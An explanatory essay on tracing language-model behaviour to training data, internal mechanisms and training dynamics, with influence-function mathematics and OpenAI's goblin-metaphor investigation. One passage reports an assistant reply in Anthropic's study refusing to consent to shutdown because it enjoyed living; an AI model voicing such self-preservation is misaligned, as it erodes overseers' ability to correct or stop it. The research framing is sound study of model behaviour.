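# Data causes and mechanism causes: explaining why an AI model behaves as it does

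## What are we asking when we ask why a model did something?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is a language model behind a conversational interface. The model's rules for choosing words come from training, a long automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its output is roughly what the developers want. Because no programmer wrote those rules, even the developers often have to investigate to find out why a model did something odd.

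From late 2025 onwards, successive versions of ChatGPT used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. We can ask why and get three kinds of answer. An answer from data identifies a cause in the training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to high rewards that the company unknowingly gave to creature metaphors while training a "Nerdy" personality. An answer from mechanism identifies a cause inside the finished model, which might be a group of components whose activity makes the word "goblin" more likely. An answer from training dynamics explains how the rewards produced that mechanism. It would also explain why a reward that OpenAI gave only under the Nerdy personality changed how the model wrote without it.

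These answers concern different parts of the same causal chain. Training uses the data to set the weights (the numbers inside the model), and the weights and what the user typed together determine how likely each possible reply is.

### From training data to behaviour

A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Roughly, it turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The intermediate values are called the model's activations. The weights stay the same across conversations, while the activations are computed anew for every input. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text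 and runs the model again. The weights and input together therefore determine the probabilities of the outputs, but usually not the output itself.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. CSET's *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave*, an introduction from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that confidently continues "to be or not to" with "the". The usual loss for one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If "be" had a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For each weight *w* the training program works out how the loss *L* would change if *w* rose slightly, and then moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers *L*:

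*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this step very many times on different pieces of text.

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text. According to CSET, a pretrained model can predict text but does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning continues the training on smaller, chosen data or with rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or another program gives them scores, called rewards, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Rewards shape the weights much as example texts do, so it makes sense to count them as data. A data cause is a fact about what a model trained on, including the rewards it received, that would have changed the behaviour if it had been different. A mechanism cause is a part or process inside the trained model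 that would change the behaviour if it were changed.

Training also involves chance, because it starts from random weights and takes its data in a shuffled order. The computer generates this randomness from a number called the random seed. Training on the same data with a different seed produces different weights and sometimes different behaviour. Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can use a checkpoint to run the model as it was when that copy was saved. A series of checkpoints records the training dynamics, meaning how the weights changed and which solutions training reached first and last.

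Training data affect a model's behaviour only through its weights. If OpenAI had deleted every training file when training ended, the model would still have talked about goblins.

### Why this rather than what?

"Why did the model write 'goblin'?" is still ambiguous. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that a why-question asks why one thing happened rather than any of a set of alternatives, called its contrast class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* retells his example, "Why is this conductor warped?" The speaker may want to know why this conductor is warped when another one is straight, or why it is warped now when it was straight before, and these questions can have different answers.

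Alan Garfinkel reached a similar view at about the same time. He liked to illustrate it with a story about the bank robber Willy Sutton, which the blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* notes is apocryphal. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that that's where the money is. His reply is true but useless to the priest, because it explains why he robs banks rather than grocery shops, and the priest wants to know why he robs rather than earning an honest living.

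Peter Lipton later added a rule for finding an answer that fits. The answer should be a cause in the history of what happened that is, or would be, absent from the history of the alternative. Morgan and Patomäki (2017), in *Contrast explanation in economics*, call this his difference condition. The rule is useful for language models because it quickly rules out facts that cannot help.

Suppose someone asks why the model wrote "goblin" rather than "bug" in one reply to one prompt. If both words had a fair probability, part of the answer is that "goblin" happened to be sampled. If "goblin" had nearly all the probability, we need to explain what in the computation on this prompt favoured it, and the natural way to do that is to identify components inside the model. We could also look for an explanation in the data, since some training examples may have made "goblin" more likely than "bug". But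 the fact that OpenAI rewarded creature metaphors does not explain why the model wrote "goblin" in this sentence and not in the one before.

If the question is instead why this model mentions goblins more than its predecessor did, whatever the two models have in common can't explain the difference. When they share an architecture and most of their pretraining text, that leaves what the developer changed between them, often the fine-tuning data or the rewards. The newer model may well have a stronger internal pattern for goblins, but the person who asked will want to know how that pattern got there.

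A third questioner wants to know why any model that went through this training would pick up a general habit, rather than one confined to the Nerdy personality. Facts about a single run can't answer this, because the question covers every seed. The rewards alone can't answer it either, because a model that mentioned goblins only in the Nerdy personality would have earned just as much. The explanation has to include the learning system's inductive bias, which is its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. This bias is part of training dynamics. The division between data and mechanism is not perfectly clean, since OpenAI thinks that later rounds of training data may have carried the habit further. Morgan and Patomäki retell a similar example from Garfinkel, in which a student's top grade depends partly on her own work and partly on the norm that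 grades should follow a certain distribution. Her work may explain why she got the A rather than her neighbour, but not why only a few people in the class got one.

*The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, a discussion note, argues that the contrastive reading and the plain reading "Why P?" are equivalent when both are properly understood. Even if so, stating the alternative is useful in practice, because leaving it unstated is how people end up with Sutton's reply. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a more serious objection. Van Fraassen lets context decide what sort of fact counts as relevant to a question, so the position of the stars at the hour of someone's death could "explain" the death, given a suitable notion of relevance. A defender can answer that current science rules astrology out. But no science of language models is settled enough to rule out bad explanations in this way,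 and a story about what was in the training data can sound right and be false. Specifying the contrast makes the question definite but does not establish whether a plausible answer is true.

### Testing a cause by changing it

The philosopher James Woodward supplied a useful test for causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives a version in which C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability distribution. An intervention deliberately changes C while holding other factors fixed, so that E can change only through C. A randomised experiment is the standard example.

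Apply this to a training example. Imagine that the fine-tuning data contain a conversation in which the assistant compares a software bug to a goblin, and that someone proposes this conversation as a cause of the habit. The direct test is to take it out, train again with everything else as before, and compare how probable "goblin" is on a fixed set of prompts. With *D* for the full training data and *z* for the conversation:

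effect of *z* = P("goblin" after training on *D*) − P("goblin" after training on *D* without *z*)

If the difference is not zero, *z* is a cause. Keeping everything else as before is hard, because removing one example can shift the order of the remaining examples in training, and that shift might be what changed the result. A careful tester keeps the order fixed, or trains many times with different seeds and compares averages. For one conversation among millions, the true difference will usually be tiny, and retraining a large model for each candidate is infeasible, so researchers estimate the effect instead of measuring it.

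The same test applies to a circuit, a set of connected components inside a model that together carry out a recognisable computation. Without retraining the model, the tester runs it on a prompt that normally leads it to mention a goblin. During the run, she overwrites the circuit's activations with values recorded on a similar prompt that doesn't. If the probability of "goblin" falls, the circuit is a cause of the behaviour on that prompt. Setting the activations to zero instead might reduce everything the model writes to gibberish, which would also stop it mentioning goblins, even if the circuit had no specific role in producing them.

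Retraining a model and overwriting its activations apply the same test, although retraining produces another model, while overwriting activations changes a single run and leaves the weights alone. Either experiment can succeed when nobody has tried the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about medicine, where a randomised trial can support the claim that a drug brings about recovery without showing how the drug works. Likewise, a developer who withdraws a reward and sees the goblins disappear has evidence that the reward caused them, but may not know the mechanism.

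Causal claims of this kind also hold only over a limited range of changes. Hooke's law gives the right force for a spring only if the spring isn't stretched too far. Similarly, a correct estimate of the effect of removing one conversation from the training data may be a poor predictor of the effect of removing ten thousand.

### Explaining and deriving

Carl Hempel, whose work from the 1940s to the 1960s set the terms of the modern debate, held instead that an explanation shows that the event was to be expected. In his deductive-nomological model, we explain an event by deducing it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. For example, we can explain Mars's position next year by deducing it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's present position and velocity. *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy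 of Science* also covers statistical forms of explanation. When a single event has only a statistical explanation, Hempel thought the premises should make the event highly probable.

A neural network seems well suited to this kind of explanation, since anyone with the weights and the input can compute the output probabilities exactly. In 2021 the philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher proposed treating a full description of the network as the laws and the input as the particular circumstances, and deducing the output from them. Andrés Páez rejects this proposal in *Axe the X in XAI* because Hempel required laws to be general, and a list of weights is a conjunction of particular facts about one artefact. That objection seems right. Páez also argues, much less convincingly, that nobody can verify which weights a network has, because many different settings would predict equally well. That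 is a reason to doubt that the training data determine the weights, but anyone who has the file containing the weights can read them directly.

Even without the requirement of generality, the derivation would include every weight in the model on equal terms, both the ones that matter for goblins and the great majority that presumably do not. Philosophers often illustrate this problem with a man who takes birth control pills as directed. Nobody who does so gets pregnant, so it follows that he will not. The deduction is valid, but the pills do not explain why he doesn't get pregnant. Woodward's test rules them out because he would not have got pregnant without them either.

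The statistical version has a different problem with language models. Suppose a model gives "goblin" a probability of 2 per cent at one point in a reply, and then samples it. Hempel's statistical account cannot explain the word, because it was unlikely. An interventionist can still explain why the probability was 2 per cent rather than 0.2 per cent, which is the useful thing to know for someone who wants to stop the model from saying "goblin".

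### A reply, a habit, an ability

Philosophers of explanation have long distinguished explaining a particular event from explaining a regularity. Páez makes a similar distinction for machine learning, between explaining a single prediction and explaining the whole trained model. Most questions about language models fall between these two, and it helps to separate questions about single outputs, persistent tendencies and capabilities.

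A single output, such as a mention of a goblin in one reply, is an event. Its explanation includes the exact prompt and, usually, some chance. A tendency is a fact about probabilities over many prompts, such as the rate at which a model mentions goblins in ordinary conversation. Chance and the peculiarities of individual prompts average out in that rate. A component that was decisive in one reply may have very little effect on the overall rate.

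A capability is what a model can do under favourable conditions, whether or not it tends to do it. Any large language model can write a story about goblins if a user asks for one, almost certainly because its pretraining text contained many stories. According to OpenAI, the tendency to mention goblins unasked came from rewards much later in training. An ability and the tendency to use it can therefore have different data causes, and removing the reward should remove the tendency but not the ability. They also require different evidence. One good story is enough to show that a model can write stories, but a run of bad ones doesn't show that it can't, because the tester may have prompted it badly. Establishing a tendency takes a sample of prompts that resembles the use people are worried about.

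### Inputs, data, components, and the place of the prompt

Researchers already have a standard way of dividing up the causes of a model's output. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe three lines of work that grew up in separate communities. For a model *f* and an input *x*, feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on *f*(*x*), data attribution gives a score to each training example, and component attribution gives one to each internal part, such as a neuron or a whole layer. ("Feature" in this usage means a piece of the input, a word or a pixel. In research on the insides of models the same term stands for a pattern in the activations that represents something, such as a topic or a tone.)

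Zhang and colleagues argue that the three differ mainly in perspective, since researchers in all of them rely on the same few techniques. One is to disturb something and observe the output, such as by covering part of a picture with a grey square, retraining without one example, or overwriting one component. Another is to use gradients to estimate the effect of such a disturbance without carrying it out. A third is to fit a simple linear model to the results of many disturbances. Their argument agrees well with Woodward's account, which counts something as a cause regardless of where in the chain one intervenes. The results are still not interchangeable. As Zhang and colleagues note, a study of the input may not reveal that a model relies on a sensitive attribute, while a study of its components finds neurons that encode a biased pattern.

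This scheme has no separate category for training dynamics. Some data-attribution methods follow a training run step by step, but they assign scores only to the training examples, not to the seed or the learning system's inductive bias.

The input has a heading, and by Woodward's test the prompt is plainly a cause. The prompt includes more than the user's words, because developers usually put hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before them. When employees noticed the goblins in GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). CSET cites a much worse case, in which somebody sabotaged the system prompt of the chatbot Grok, and it then kept turning conversations to conspiracy theories about "white genocide" in South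 Africa.

The prompt explains why a model behaved differently in one conversation than in another. Explanations based on data, mechanism and training dynamics take a prompt, or a range of prompts, as given and explain why this model responds to it as it does when a different model would not. For example, an older version of ChatGPT was less likely to produce a goblin when asked for the same metaphor, and nothing in the request accounts for that. The prompt is also by far the easiest of these causes to test, since anyone can edit it and run the model again within seconds, so it makes sense to test it first. Otherwise, an investigator who compares two models under different system prompts may spend weeks searching the training data for the source of a difference that the prompts caused.

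## How is a behaviour traced to individual training examples?

Researchers can directly test whether a training example caused a behaviour by deleting the example and training the model again, which statisticians call leave-one-out retraining. This works well for a small model that trains in seconds, but a single pretraining run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars, and ranking a million examples would take a million runs.

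Training data attribution methods estimate how much particular examples contributed to a behaviour, usually without repeated retraining. The best known is the influence function, a formula from 1970s statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought into deep learning in 2017. It estimates how the model would change if one example counted very slightly more or less in training, then extrapolates to removing that example entirely.

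### Deriving the influence function

Suppose there are *N* training examples. Write *θ* for all the model's weights together and *L*(*z*ᵢ, *θ*) for the loss on example *z*ᵢ. Training tries to minimise the average loss, where Σ adds up over all the examples:

*J*(*θ*) = (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, *θ*)

The classical derivation assumes that *J* has a single lowest point, *θ̂*, and that training reaches it. If one example, *z*, is given a little extra weight *ε*, training minimises *J*(*θ*) + *ε L*(*z*, *θ*) instead, and the lowest point moves to *θ̂*(*ε*). Setting *ε* to −1/*N* cancels the example's share of the average, which amounts to deleting it.

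At a lowest point the slope is zero in every direction. The gradient, written ∇, is the list of slopes, one for each weight, so

∇*J*(*θ̂*(*ε*)) + *ε* ∇*L*(*z*, *θ̂*(*ε*)) = 0

This holds for every small *ε*, so the left-hand side does not change as *ε* changes. Differentiating it at *ε* = 0 gives

*H* · d*θ̂*/d*ε* + ∇*L*(*z*, *θ̂*) = 0

*H* is the Hessian, a square table of the second derivatives of *J*. Its entry for two weights is the rate at which the slope along one of them changes as the other moves, so the whole table describes how sharply the loss curves around *θ̂*. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

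d*θ̂*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ̂*)

We usually care less about the weights than about something the model does. Let *f*(*θ*) be any quantity that depends smoothly on the weights, such as the log-probability of a particular reply or even the activity of an internal circuit. The chain rule turns the movement of the weights into a change in *f*, and multiplying by −1/*N* gives the predicted effect of deleting *z*:

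change in *f* ≈ (1/*N*) · ∇*f*(*θ̂*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ̂*)

The symbol ᵀ means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The rightmost term, ∇*L*, is the direction in which the weights move once training no longer keeps the loss on *z* low. *H*⁻¹ makes that shift large in directions where the loss is nearly flat and small in directions where it curves steeply, because moving the weights in a steep direction would raise the loss on the other examples. ∇*f* converts the shift into a change in the behaviour. An example gets a high score if removing it from training would move the weights in a direction that changes *f* a lot.

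### A worked example with four numbers

A toy model with one weight, *θ*, estimates the average of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss for each number *x* is (*θ* − *x*)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so *θ̂* = 4. We want to know how far the estimate would move without the 10.

The gradient of the loss on the 10 is 2(4 − 10) = −12. The second derivative of the average loss is 2, so *H*⁻¹ is 1/2. The quantity of interest is the estimate itself, so ∇*f* is 1. The formula predicts a shift of 1/4 × 1/2 × (−12) = −1.5. The true shift is −2, since the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

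The formula falls short because it uses the curvature of the full data. Deleting the 10 reduces that curvature by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5, so the remaining numbers move the estimate further. Using 1.5 instead of 2 in the formula gives exactly −2.

For a mean, the true shift is always *N*/(*N* − 1) times the predicted one, so with a million numbers the error would be one part in a million. The error grows if we delete a large share of the data. For example, deleting both the 3 and the 10 moves the mean by −2.5, but the two separate predictions add up to only −1.25.

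### Scaling the formula up to language models

*H* has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 52 billion weights, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, making it too large to store or invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) instead uses an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). Most of the team worked at the AI company Anthropic.

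They first replaced *H* with a closely related matrix that never has negative curvature, and added a small constant to its diagonal so that an inverse always exists, a step known as damping. EK-FAC then ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, it builds the curvature from two much smaller tables, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its part of *H* would have 16 trillion entries, while the two small tables have 17 million in total. Finally, the method finds the main axes of this approximate curvature and remeasures the curvature along each one. In the team's tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the standard iterative method and orders of magnitude faster.

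The remaining step is to compute the gradient of every training example, which for the whole pretraining text takes about as much compute as pretraining did. The team tried two ways to reduce this computation. One was to search only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the reply, which biases the search towards similar wording. The other was to compress the gradients of many replies, hold them in memory together, and compare each training gradient with all of them at once.

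Other methods compress the training gradients. TRAK, from 2023, projects each gradient onto a much smaller number of random directions, which roughly preserves how closely two gradients align. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that a successor, LoRIF, extended this kind of attribution to models with 70 billion parameters (weights) by compressing the projected gradients further. TracIn needs less computation because it leaves out the curvature and sums the alignment between the two gradients over the course of training.

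A very different approach is to actually retrain the model many times, each time on a different random subset of the data, and record how each resulting model behaves. The researcher then fits a linear model that predicts the behaviour based on which examples were in the subset, and each example's coefficient is its score. Zhang and colleagues describe these "datamodels" as effective but very computationally demanding, because the linear model has one coefficient per training example and fitting them requires a great many trained models.

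### Anthropic's results from 2023

Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. In one reply they traced, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about the election of an Anglican bishop in the newly independent United States. For the largest model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal talks with its crew before a parting, and the next was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. The team concluded that the refusal came from imitation at an abstract level, since no sequence contained anything close to the reply.

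Influence was unevenly distributed, but no single sequence dominated. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the reply. An influence score of 1 would mean that one more copy of a sequence multiplies the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. For the eight replies that the team plotted, no sequence scored that high, and scores above 0.1 were rare. Famous quotations were the exception. Their top sequences all contained the quoted passage, which shows that the method can detect copying.

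The oddest finding was that a sentence's influence depended on its word order. The researchers made up a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and calculated how strongly different phrasings of it influenced the model's ability to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Sentences that gave the office before the name had a strong influence. The influence was much weaker when the name came first, and it stayed the same when the researchers deleted the part about the presidency, so it seems to have come from the name alone.

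The assistant's replies came from a larger, fine-tuned model, but the influence scores are for smaller models before fine-tuning. The scores are therefore evidence about how a model learns to give such a reply, but provide little evidence about why the assistant gave that reply rather than another. The team also did not check the scores against retraining, which would have taken too much compute.

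### Does the formula predict the result of retraining?

Real training breaks the assumptions behind the formula. A neural network has many lowest points, and which one training heads for depends on where it starts. Developers also usually stop training before it reaches any of them. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters. They trained several kinds of network, deleted one random training example at a time, and compared the formula's predictions with the effect as calculated in different ways. The table gives the correlations (1 would be perfect agreement) for networks that classify handwritten digits.

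| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last column is for what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. It describes what would happen if we adjusted the finished model to forget one example while keeping its weights and its predictions on the training data close to what they were. The influence function formula estimates this effect well, but it estimates the effect of retraining without the example badly. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different effect from the one people had assumed.

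That is a good defence if the aim is to find mislabelled data, since the proximal question works just as well for that. It is weaker if we want to explain how a model came to behave as it does, because a small adjustment to a finished model doesn't show whether the model would have developed the behaviour without the example. Grosse and colleagues, who used the proximal response as their standard of accuracy, expected their scores to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits during training. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions did poorly on most of the tasks they tried. They blamed errors in approximating the curvature, uncertainty over whether fine-tuning had converged, and the fact that a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

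*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) makes much better predictions but requires more computation. It does not assume that training reaches a lowest point. A training run is a long series of updates, each of which depends on how heavily each example is weighted. *MAGIC* applies the chain rule backwards through every update, from the final behaviour to the weight on each example, to compute the exact derivative that the classical formula only approximates. This requires the training run to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weighting of the data have small and regular effects. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, but they can often be modified to be.

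To test a method like this, researchers delete many random subsets of the training data, retrain the model without each one, and compare the changes the method predicted with the actual changes. The rank correlation between the two is called the linear datamodeling score. With a random 1 per cent of the data deleted each time, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, while earlier methods scored 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance.

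Each behaviour needs its own backward pass through the whole training run, which takes an amount of compute comparable to training. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this compute by sending combinations of behaviours through a single pass and then reconstructing the separate scores. Their method outperforms existing alternatives with the same compute, but their language model had only 92 million parameters. For the largest models, researchers still have to choose between scores that are feasible to compute and scores that predict the effects of retraining well.

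### The same data with a different seed

A training example may matter more in a model trained with one random seed than in one trained with another. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all vary considerably when only the order of the data changes.

Ilyas and Engstrom split the error of any prediction into two parts. The first is the distance between the prediction and the average result over many training runs, which a better method can reduce. The second is the variation between runs, which the data cannot explain. They avoid the second part by fixing the seed and the order of the data, then asking how that particular run would have gone with different data. To explain the behaviour of a model already in use, the relevant question is probably about the run that produced it. Choosing data for the next model requires the average, which Ilyas and Engstrom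 suggest estimating by repeating the calculation over several seeds.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, think the average is still too narrow a measure. They treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the data, and ask how deleting an example changes the whole distribution. In a small curve-fitting task, deleting the example that changed the distribution most moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between training runs. A different example moved the average most.

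This may also explain the poor results for retraining from scratch. Deleting one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution, so comparing two single runs may mostly measure noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write, "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy." They also prove that differentiating through a training run gives results that approach the classical formula as training continues, under conditions much weaker than requiring the loss to have a single lowest point. In a small regression task, the two sets of predictions reached a correlation of about 90 per cent late in training. This strengthens the case for the formula, but only for runs long enough to settle, which may not include those of the largest models.

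Reinforcement learning creates a further difficulty because the model trains on answers it wrote itself. If OpenAI had withheld the reward for one goblin metaphor, later versions of the model would have written slightly different answers and received different rewards. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that when a learner can alter its own future data, an example's influence includes its effect on that data. A calculation that holds the rest of the recorded data fixed omits this effect.

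### Text that resembles an output and text that caused it

Training text that resembles a model's output may not have helped to produce it. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of attribution. A corroborative source supports what the model wrote, as a web page about the moon supports the answer that its diameter is 3,475 kilometres. A contributive source is a piece of training data that helped cause the model to write it.

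A document can corroborate a model's output without having contributed to it, or the reverse. A page published after training ended can corroborate an answer, but the model cannot have learned from it. The desert story in Anthropic's study may well have contributed to the assistant's refusal, though it corroborates nothing. Some uses need both kinds of source. A lawyer who drafts a document with a language model needs sources that confirm it complies with local law, and may also want to know which training documents it borrows from. Only contribution matters for explaining the model's behaviour. A search of ChatGPT's training data for goblins would presumably find plenty of fairy tales, which may explain how the model knows the word, but not why one version used it more than the last.

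Tests of attribution methods often blur this distinction. A common test, fact tracing, checks whether a method ranks the documents that state a fact above the rest, although a model may have learned the fact from other documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, which it could have learned only from the documents stating them. They then added distractors, documents phrased exactly like the test question but about something else. These reduced TRAK's recall, the share of the true sources it found, almost to zero. BM25, a keyword search, did well throughout, but only because the invented facts contained distinctive words that also appeared in the questions.

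Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. If the trained model gives a word a probability *p*, the gradient of the usual loss, −ln *p*, is (1 − *p*) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. For a word that the model now predicts with a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundred times smaller than the log-odds gradient. The words that taught the model the fact therefore contribute little to the score, because the model has learned to predict them, and the score depends mostly on irrelevant words in the same document. Switching to log-odds moved one true source from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12. Combining log-odds with a score based only on the highest-scoring words in each document raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

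They also tested contribution on an existing set of real facts by deleting the top-ranked documents, retraining the model, and measuring the drop in its accuracy on those facts. With the largest deletion, using log-odds increased the drop from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK. Making both changes increased the drop from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC. Such a drop is much better evidence that the documents had been teaching the model something than recall is.

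Researchers have rarely tested attribution to ordinary pretraining text in this way. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that an example can score highly because it shares with the output a different feature that tends to occur alongside the property under investigation. A list of top-ranked examples that looks convincing is therefore a hypothesis about the cause, and the way to test it is to delete those examples and retrain the model.

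### When no single example makes a difference

Suppose that a model shows a behaviour if and only if at least three training examples support it, and that the training set contains five such examples. Deleting any one or two of them leaves at least three, so the behaviour stays. By the leave-one-out test, none of the five has any effect, yet deleting all five removes the behaviour. Woodward's test for causes gives the same result, because the behaviour changes under an intervention on the whole group but not on any single example.

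Estimating the leave-one-out effect more accurately would not help, because the true effect is zero. The exact derivative is also zero, since slightly changing the weight of one example doesn't bring the group near the threshold. The standard test would probably miss the problem too. Randomly deleting 1 per cent of the data removes three or more of the five examples only about once in 100,000 tries, so a method could score 0.96 on the test and still give all five a score of zero.

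Methods that delete more data give a different answer. Suppose a researcher fits a datamodel to training runs that each use a random half of the data. Any one of the five examples changes the behaviour when exactly two of the other four are present, which happens in 6 of 16 cases, so its coefficient is 0.375. If each run kept 99 per cent of the data, the coefficient would be about 0.0006. The scores describe the same examples and the same behaviour, and differ only in how much of the other data is missing when we measure an example's effect.

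Data Shapley, a method borrowed from game theory, averages over all these possibilities. If the five examples are added in a random order, the behaviour always appears when the third is added, so that example gets the credit. Each example has a one-in-five chance of being third, so each gets a score of 1/5. This seems a fair way to share credit, and would suit a scheme for paying the owners of training data. The scores are less useful as predictions, because deleting an example with a score of 1/5 does not remove a fifth of the behaviour. Calculating them exactly would also require retraining on every possible subset of the data, so researchers approximate them.

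Real models are unlikely to have such a sharp threshold, but they do have redundant training data. When Yu and colleagues raised the number of documents stating each invented fact from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. We should expect some decline from any accurate estimate of the leave-one-out effect, since deleting one document out of fifty hardly matters. But with log-odds and the highest-scoring words, even a simple comparison of gradients found all fifty documents in one of the hardest settings, where it had previously found almost none. The altered score no longer estimates the effect of deleting one document, because the model was not trained on log-odds, but it is better at finding a group of documents worth deleting together.

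There may therefore be no good answer to which example is responsible, even for someone who could retrain the model without limit. In the toy case, deleting any of ten sets of three examples would end the behaviour, and there is no reason to favour one set over another. Anthropic's results suggest that many ordinary replies are similar, with a great many sequences each contributing a little. It usually makes more sense to ask which kind of data is responsible and to delete or reweight all of it at once, as developers do when they audit whole datasets and reward signals.

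## How do developers find the stage of training that produced a habit?

To find the stage of training that produced a habit, developers rely mostly on usage logs, checkpoints, records of rewards and smaller experiments, because retraining a large commercial model without one stage is usually too expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an investigation of this kind in spring 2026. OpenAI worked mainly from its records, while Anthropic mainly tried out remedies.

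### Following the goblins back to a reward

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began by checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These counts rule out the possibility that employees had just started noticing words that were always there, but they don't show that training caused the increase, because users might have begun asking about different things.

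GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in goblin mentions, and OpenAI compared them across the personalities that users can choose for ChatGPT. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up a general internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities. Training could explain the difference, but so could the Nerdy system prompt, which tells the model to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness and might bring out goblins in any model. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games.

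Comparing versions makes both explanations less likely. According to OpenAI's chart, goblin mentions rose from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 by 3,881 per cent under the Nerdy personality, 737 per cent under Quirky, 265 per cent under Friendly and 64 per cent under the default. They fell under Efficient and Professional. If the Nerdy prompt and the people who chose it stayed roughly the same, neither can explain a fortyfold increase, so the model itself must have changed.

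OpenAI next looked at the rewards. It used Codex to compare reinforcement learning answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The answers compared were to the same task, so the higher scores can't be explained by goblins turning up more often on tasks where scores were high anyway.

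The audit doesn't show that the words themselves raised the scores. Answers with goblins in them are probably more playful in other ways too, and may have scored higher for their playfulness. OpenAI could check by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in finished answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. The distinction matters for repairing the reward but less for finding the stage responsible, since reinforcement learning makes everything in a high-scoring answer more probable, including its incidental words.

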